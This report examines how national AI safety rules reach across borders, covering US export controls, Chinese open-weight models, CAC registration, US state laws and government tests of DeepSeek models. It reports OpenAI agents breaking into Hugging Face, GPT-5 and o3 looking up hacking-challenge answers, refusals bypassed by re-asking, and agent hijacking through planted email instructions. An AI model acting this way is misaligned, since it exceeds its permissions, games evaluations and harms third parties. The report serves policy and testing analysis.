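# AI safety rules across borders: China, the West and the limits of national safeguards

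## How far a country's AI rules reach

AI safety rules are the laws, licences, tests and pledges with which governments and companies try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) models from doing harm. Almost all are national or, in the European Union's case, regional. But someone in one country can use a model that runs on computers in a second and comes from a company in a third, so each of the three governments can regulate only part of the arrangement.

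On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred the American company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The department used its export control powers, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to certain places, people or uses. Its letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on use, should prevent. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious. It still complied, and the only way it saw to do so immediately was to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans.

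Five weeks later Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3. According to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026), Moonshot described it as the largest open-weight model in the world, with performance approaching Fable's. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Moonshot put the weights online on 27 July, as WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) reported. Four days earlier, the American and British governments' testing bodies had reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, though it was much less capable at them than the best American models. Washington could not do to Moonshot what it had done to Anthropic, and once the weights were online, Moonshot itself could not have withdrawn the model.

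### Four points at which a state can reach a developer

A state can regulate a developer, meaning the company or laboratory that trains a model, if the developer operates in the state's territory, does business in its market, uses inputs it supplies, or consents to regulation.

A country has the most power over AI companies that operate in its territory. Anthropic has its offices and staff in the United States, so a single letter was enough to cut off users worldwide from two of its models. The same letter would have had no effect on a company with no people or assets under American law.

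A market-access rule sets conditions that a foreign developer must meet to sell or offer its model in a country. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers companies that place models on the European market, regardless of where they are headquartered. Such a rule has more force when the developer wants that market's customers more. A developer that stays out of the market doesn't have to comply and can still offer its models everywhere else.

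Inputs are the chips, cloud computing and existing models that a developer needs from abroad. The main example of controls on them is American licensing of advanced chips bound for China. These controls can reach a developer with no presence in the controlling state's territory or market, but they limit how much a company can train, not how carefully it does so, and they come too late for models that already exist. They also give the target a reason to find substitutes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* describes DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Models can also be an input through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, while several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from it.

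The remaining route is consent, through a treaty between governments or a company's own pledge. In May 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which no American statute could have made it do. Any government or company can in principle consent, but only those that do are bound, and without verification the other parties have to rely on the signatory's word. Voluntary arrangements can be narrow even at home. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of the day) for cyber risk, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it reportedly leaves out open ones so far.

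### What open weights and rented computers do to enforcement

Rules based on territory or market depend on the developer keeping control of its model. The developer of a closed model keeps that control because users send their requests to its servers. It can watch for abuse, filter requests and answers with classifiers, ban accounts, repair a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model. A government that can reach the developer can order any of these measures.

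Publishing a model's weights ends that control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access, so nobody can apply them to every copy. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can often undo it easily. In UK AISI's tests this was hardly necessary, because DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past those refusals by asking again.

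A market rule has a related weakness, because an open-weight model can be used in a market its developer has not entered. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights get round this shortage, since other companies can host the model on their own machines. An American firm can then serve Moonshot's model to American customers from American data centres, even if Moonshot has no contracts in the country.

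The state can still act against the host and the user. In late July the White House hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. By the end of that week 235 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Google and OpenAI, had signed an open letter against restrictions on open models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese digest of work by the research firm RedMonk, reports these events and gives a sense of what a ban would disrupt. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, the Chinese share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. That count leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, probably by a lot. A ban would keep K3 out of law-abiding American firms, but it would do little to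 stop a criminal with a private copy and nothing to stop a user in Brazil.

Open weights also have benefits for safety. Users can keep data on their own machines, and researchers can study the models' internals. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, used Zhipu's GLM to defend itself during a cyberattack in July after closed models had refused to help. Foreign customers who lost Fable overnight in June learned the value of a model that no government can switch off, though that same property prevents regulators from controlling it.

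Rented computing also makes rules based on territory harder to apply. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in a data centre elsewhere in Asia and serve users in several other jurisdictions. A law that applies to "models trained here" may not cover the model in either the developer's country or the data centre's. But unlike downloaded weights, rented computing can be withdrawn by the provider, which gives governments an opening to regulate AI through the inputs used to build it. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington has tightened its rules on such rentals and that Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases as a result.

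### The developers

Most of the strongest models come from eleven companies, five American and six Chinese. Mistral, in France, is the main European developer.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Closed, apart from the smaller gpt-oss models |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude, including Fable and Mythos | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini, Gemma | Gemini closed, Gemma open |
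| Meta | United States | Llama, Muse | Llama open, Muse Spark closed |
| xAI | United States | Grok | Leading models closed |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V and R series | Open |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi | Open |
| Zhipu (also Z.ai) | China | GLM | Mostly open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Some open, some closed |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M series | Mostly open |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo | Mostly open |
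| Mistral | France | Mistral | Some open, some closed |

Among the most capable models, the open ones and the Chinese ones are nearly the same group. But Alibaba keeps some Qwen models closed, and Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. The distinction matters because most of the numbers that follow compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States.

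### How far behind the open models are

Estimates for 2026 run from about two months to nine. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people are measuring.

The most careful general estimate of how far open models lag behind the best models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and measured how long it had been since the best model of all was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test was generous to open models. Epoch AI recomputed the scores many times on resampled data and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

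Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. The margins of error overlap widely, so whether K2.6 had caught up depends on how certain one wants to be.

Epoch AI also gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. And the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so the comparison leaves those models out.

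UK AISI measured cyber skills only. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, which require long chains of correct steps, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Overall, it estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured through most of 2025. By October the trend looked less clear, because Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. That index is a different measure from UK AISI's, so the two results do not establish that the gap has widened again.

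The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a day each day between releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi, the leading Chinese one. This is evidence against treating the open-closed gap as a gap between the two countries. Tom's Hardware's figure of "up to nine months" is a guess about what tighter chip rules and a clampdown on distillation may do, not a measurement.

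A fair working estimate for late 2026 is that open models trail closed American ones by three to seven months, with cyber towards the upper end. A safeguard on the closed models can therefore keep a capability out of general circulation for roughly that long before an open model offers something similar without the safeguard. UK AISI calls this period preparation time for defenders. It adds that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

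### Three risks and what a national rule can do about them

Arguments about AI rules and China often conflate three dangers. Someone may misuse a model to do harm. A model may do harm that nobody asked for. Or a rival state may gain a military or economic advantage from having better models. A purely national rule affects each of these dangers differently.

A country's AI rules are most effective against accidents, because accidents start with a developer that trains, tests or deploys a model badly, and a state can regulate developers at home. American law could have required better containment before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, whatever China did. But a badly contained model abroad can reach computers anywhere, and anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model can have accidents of their own.

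The risk of misuse depends on the least guarded model that is good enough for the job. A strict national rule stops people who depend on the models it covers, but only until an open model catches up. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that this had in effect happened. That was premature, since K3 fell far short of the leading American models a month later, but he has a point about less demanding attacks. In October, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). Rules on closed American models can't prevent such attacks. A national rule can therefore lower the risk of misuse, mostly for a matter of months, which is worthwhile if defenders use the time.

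A domestic safety rule cannot reduce a rival country's advantage, and may increase it if compliance slows domestic developers. Controls on inputs can reduce that advantage, but they act on the other country. The June order mixed the aims of preventing misuse and reducing a rival's advantage. It responded to a jailbreak, a misuse problem, with a nationality test, even though jailbreaks work equally well for Americans.

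Fear of the rival is also the most common argument against having any rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so they should make that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough, and that in practice the answer is always "larger". She argues that China's supposed advantages do not help it at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the chips to turn that power into computing. And of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

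Qian is persuasive about the psychology, but the arithmetic still supports part of Amodei's argument. If the lead is between three and seven months, a rule that adds a few weeks of testing per model for American developers uses up little of it, so competition with China is a poor reason to reject such a rule. A year-long halt would use up the whole lead unless China halted too.

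## What Chinese and American law require of AI developers

In an interview broadcast by CBS on 8 November 2026, President Trump told the columnist Ross Douthat that he didn't mind guardrails on AI so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). He explained his worry by saying, "We're leading number one. And China has no guardrails, by the way" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). He had made the same claim on Fox News in September, adding that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*.

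A Chinese company must pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public, and no American law requires anything similar. But the review mostly concerns what the chatbot says about politics and society. There is considerable truth in the claim that Chinese law does little about weapons, hacking or AI escaping human control, though it was less true in November than a year earlier.

### Whom the Chinese rules cover

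The main Chinese text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. AGORA has an English translation. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface.

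The Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally, or sell it only abroad, without being covered. The Measures also have no provision on publishing weights. Someone in Brazil who downloads a Chinese model may benefit from refusals that the developer trained into it for the Chinese market, but the Measures do not protect that person.

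If a foreign service reaches users in mainland China and breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking. China can enforce this market-access rule at its own network border without the company's cooperation, whereas an American state has no such border.

Companies that the Measures cover must use lawfully obtained training data. When they find illegal output, they must stop it, retrain the model where necessary and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can require them to explain their data and algorithms. The Measures refer regulators to the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws rather than setting their own fines. Regulators can also suspend a service.

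The most demanding provision, Article 17, requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators have interpreted this broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots.

### How a chatbot gets registered

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot. Its first job is to test the data and the model itself. The clearest guide to what regulators expect is TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024. A national standard succeeded it in November 2025. The 2024 document set these minimums:

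| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers in general | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
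| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The questions cover 31 risks. Eight of these, such as incitement to subvert the state, fall under "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and privacy violations. The start-up can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive, because the last row of the table requires the chatbot to answer acceptable questions about Chinese politics, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects.

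Next, the start-up sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with its question bank, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling training data and its user agreement. Officials then question the model themselves. The Financial Times' *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) described companies going through several rounds of this, sometimes without being told clearly why they had failed. If the provincial officials are satisfied, they pass the file to the national CAC, which makes the final decision and adds the service to a public list. By the end of 2024 the list had 302 entries. A company that builds on someone else's registered model can use a simpler, local procedure.

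Once a chatbot goes live, other duties apply. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated material both visibly and in the file's metadata. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC has penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules.

If the start-up's chatbot acts as a companion, it also falls under rules on human-like services that took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft of those rules would have made providers hand the conversation to a person when a user threatened suicide. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, found companies worried about compliance when she visited that summer. She writes in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* that some removed their AI agents from app stores.

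These requirements place a real burden on developers, much of it before the product earns any money, but they mainly control content. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang also find that the Measures focus particularly on the content of public-facing services. TC260-003 lists self-replication, deception of humans, malware and biological or chemical weapons as risks developers should pay attention to, but it sets no test for any of them. Its pass marks would be the wrong kind of test for these risks anyway, because a failure rate of one in ten can be tolerable for tasteless remarks but not for usable nerve agent recipes.

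### Chinese rules on hacking, weapons and loss of control

China has mostly handled the gravest risks through guidance. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, under the CAC's direction, and has revised it each September since. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how the framework's language has become more specific. The first version did not rule out that an AI could obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence could come first, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle.

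TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. Its preface warns of automated cyberattacks and of models that have begun to improve themselves, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. A new appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Research institutes and companies helped to draft the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

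China's Foreign Ministry described the framework as a set of recommendations in a briefing reported by ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A developer commits no offence by ignoring them, although Mills's article describes the framework as mandating controls.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, also signed voluntary commitments through an industry alliance, with no penalty for breaking them. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be more open about what their models can do.

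In 2026 the government began to turn some of this guidance into obligations. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a policy on agents that the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued in May. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. A requirement to get better is hard to enforce, but China has started to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which should be more concrete. Brian Tse, the head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

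Other projects are at an earlier stage. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported in July that the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models that covers data leaks and false answers, among other subjects. On 3 November an official at the planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for models from development to operation. He also said developers must disclose incidents and security flaws, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. The plan includes transition periods, so companies probably have some time.

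### China's draft export list

A proposed export control is the Chinese proposal that matters most to people in other countries. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself.

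The draft would also require a licence for the most advanced models. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville interprets this as covering any model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total measures how much computing went into training.) The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead links the parameter threshold to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. Under that reading, fewer models would need a licence.

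The Commerce Ministry says it aims to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. The government also has commercial and strategic reasons, since the same draft covers solar panels and gene therapies. The draft would fill part of the gap in the 2023 Measures, which protect the public in mainland China, because an export ban on hacking tools would mainly protect people elsewhere.

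How much protection the draft would give depends on how officials treat open weights. It does not cover open-source technology that is already public, and it offers "automatic licensing" for open-source exports, which could be a formality. The registration requirement already applies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies since the day of the announcement, and interprets this as Beijing collecting data before it decides what to license. The draft has not ended open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministries were still taking comments.

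The draft export ban may have changed what companies release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before launching it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. The timing suggests that the draft had an effect, but the companies also had other motives. Tencent's chief AI scientist said that models were approaching the point where they could do real harm, and withholding weights helps a company charge for access. Zhipu was already reviewing GLM-5.3 for security in August, two months before the draft appeared.

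### What American states and the White House require

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The nearest American equivalents to China's rules are state laws and a voluntary accord.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Applies to | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar thresholds | Six American signatories |
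| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Chinese developer with local users | Covered if it meets the thresholds | Covered if it meets the thresholds | Not covered |

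SB 53 covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, where the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. Large developers must explain publicly how they assess these risks, at what point they would act, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, a use that China's 2023 Measures exempt.

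But California does not examine models before their release or set a safety standard that models must meet. A developer could comply with the law by publishing a rather weak framework and following it, but it may not ignore its own framework or mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers, who may be the state's best source of information about what happens inside a laboratory.

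SB 53 is not limited to American companies, and publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it. The law's thresholds are a bigger obstacle to covering Chinese developers than their nationality. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on its V3 model lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of California's threshold. Newer models have surely taken more, but an efficient developer can still get close to the frontier while staying below the threshold. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, which counts affiliated companies, so a large enough Qwen model would bring it under the full law. A start-up like Moonshot might have only the lighter duties, and the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers.

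Collecting a penalty would be harder still. California's attorney general would need a court with jurisdiction over the company and, in practice, something of value that the court could reach. Alibaba has American investors and customers to lose, but a Beijing laboratory that puts its model weights on a public website may have very little to lose in the United States.

New York's law has much the same structure, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so it would cover a foreign developer with users there. Illinois' SB 315 is another state-level measure.

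Trump has tried to remove these state laws, which are the strongest guardrails on American AI developers. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that an executive order of December 2025 tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tells Trump's AI adviser to prepare a single federal law to replace them.

The White House accord does not replace legal requirements. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump. No Chinese company has signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could give it some value if the auditor has proper access and publishes its findings.

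### Is Trump right that China has no guardrails?

Trump's claim is easiest to defend as a claim about extreme risks, since Douthat had been asking him about AI companies' own warnings of disaster. China has no law in force that requires developers to show that their models won't help build a biological weapon, and no equivalent of SB 53's duty to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. Outsiders also cannot check how strictly the CAC tests models, because it publishes the names of the services it registers but not their test results.

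But American federal law doesn't require such proof either. When Trump was asked in the same interview how the government would manage the risk, he named the Justice Department. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes his story of officials telling the head of a large AI company to "get ready to go to jail". In September he had cited the government's ban on contracts with Anthropic, which a federal judge had already ruled illegal. These are acts of executive discretion, as was the June order that shut down Fable and Mythos. If they count as guardrails, it's hard to see why the Chinese state's far greater discretion shouldn't. Douthat made roughly this point when he replied that China has the guardrail of a totalitarian state.

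The claim that China cares only about protecting the Communist Party does the most harm when people use it to argue against American rules. Sacks often hears it from Western commentators, who she says use it to obstruct new safeguards in the United States. She accepts that censorship is central to the Chinese system, but points to a September report linked to the CAC that covers attacks on infrastructure and catastrophic loss of control, and calls for evaluations before deployment. That report is not law, but it is evidence against the claim.

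Chinese developers already face burdens that American developers do not. They have to build question banks, wait for officials and sometimes withdraw products. If regulation alone decided the race, China would be at a disadvantage. SB 53 requires a company with more than $500 million in revenue to write, publish and follow a safety plan. That requirement is unlikely to put the United States behind China, let alone far behind.

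### What the developers publish

AI developers can do more for safety than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The indicators covered areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI.

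Anthropic scored 2.67 and OpenAI 2.31, each a C+, and Google DeepMind scored 2.08, a C. The other five scored much lower and close together: xAI 1.17, Zhipu 1.12, Meta 1.10, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98. The top three are American, but xAI and Meta, which are also American, did about as badly as the three Chinese companies, so "Western practice" is not a very useful category here.

An index of this kind mostly measures what companies disclose, which puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage in one respect. The assessment that the Hangzhou start-up gives to the CAC may contain thousands of test questions, but it earns no credit if nobody outside the government can read it. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing therefore scores the same as one that doesn't test. Disclosure still has some value in itself, because outsiders can hold a company to a published promise.

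The opposite error is to give credit for documents that don't prevent accidents. OpenAI came second in December 2025, and seven months later its agents broke into Hugging Face. A better framework on paper might have made the break-in less likely, but it didn't prevent it.

Direct tests avoid some of these problems. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI and in July 2025 published test results for Chinese and Western models. The framework set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. Those models are long out of date, and the cyberattack result in particular is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can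 do.

In its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, based on its own tests. It rated the complete service higher because a separate filter also checked the conversations. People who download R1 get the model without that filter, a difference that neither the registration rules nor a disclosure index captures well.

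Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. This autumn's cuts to cyber functions support her argument, but the evidence for them so far comes largely from the companies that made them. A developer's claim to have weakened a model's hacking skills needs the same outside testing as a claim to have strengthened them.

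## Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, one of them jointly with UK AISI. The Chinese models trailed the best American ones overall in each evaluation, and most of them were also easier to misuse. Why they were easier to misuse is less clear, since the Chinese models tested have open weights and most of the American ones do not.

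CAISI has a stake in the result. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and its parent department also runs American export controls. When the first results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a good reason to examine CAISI's test design closely, but CAISI has also published findings that embarrass American companies. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 looked up answers to hacking challenges online, which DeepSeek's R1 models did not do. OpenAI also credits CAISI with finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using.

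### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

One set of tests concerned agent hijacking, in which a stranger hides an instruction in something the agent reads. An email to an agent that manages someone's inbox might, for example, tell it to forward the user's password. The testers planted such instructions and recorded whether the agent followed them. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware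 and passed on login details. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in one set of tests V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempts, and the leading American model in none.

The ratio of 12 depends on which attacks the testers try. In an earlier CAISI test of an American model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, known attacks succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks written specifically for it succeeded 81% of the time. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once. But CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that some models were hijacked far more often than others, so a large gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals is quite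 plausible.

With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These figures show only how often the models answered, and an answer can still be useless to a criminal, so CAISI's later tests also scored how much relevant detail the answers contained.

CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

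The weakest claim was about price. NIST announced that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini, a small model CAISI had chosen as a match for V3.1. The comparison is legitimate, but it gives little indication of what DeepSeek's customers would have paid for the leading American models.

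### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

In its next test of a DeepSeek model, CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
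| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

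The combined score comes from a method that examiners use to compare students who have taken different tests. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the gap between the two determines the model's chance of success. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a lead of 200 points multiplies them by about 3.2.

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 200 points stronger has odds of 3.2 to 1, or a chance of about 76%. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, which turns a 50% chance into 93%. The same lead makes almost no difference on a task that V4 Pro already solves 99% of the time.

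To convert the gap in points into months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 Pro most resembled, which was GPT-5, then eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The table shows that the disagreement comes mainly from three of the nine benchmarks. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on CAISI's own hacking benchmark, the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. On the other six, it was ahead or at most five points behind. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or check whether its tasks happen to favour American models. But developers can't train on its questions either, so a private test is the better guide if public questions have leaked into training data. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results.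 It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a badly configured model is unlikely to explain the gaps.

Each domain counted equally towards V4 Pro's score, and the model had only one benchmark each for cyber and abstract reasoning, so those two benchmarks made up two-fifths of the score. CAISI estimated the cyber result from a subset of the tasks.

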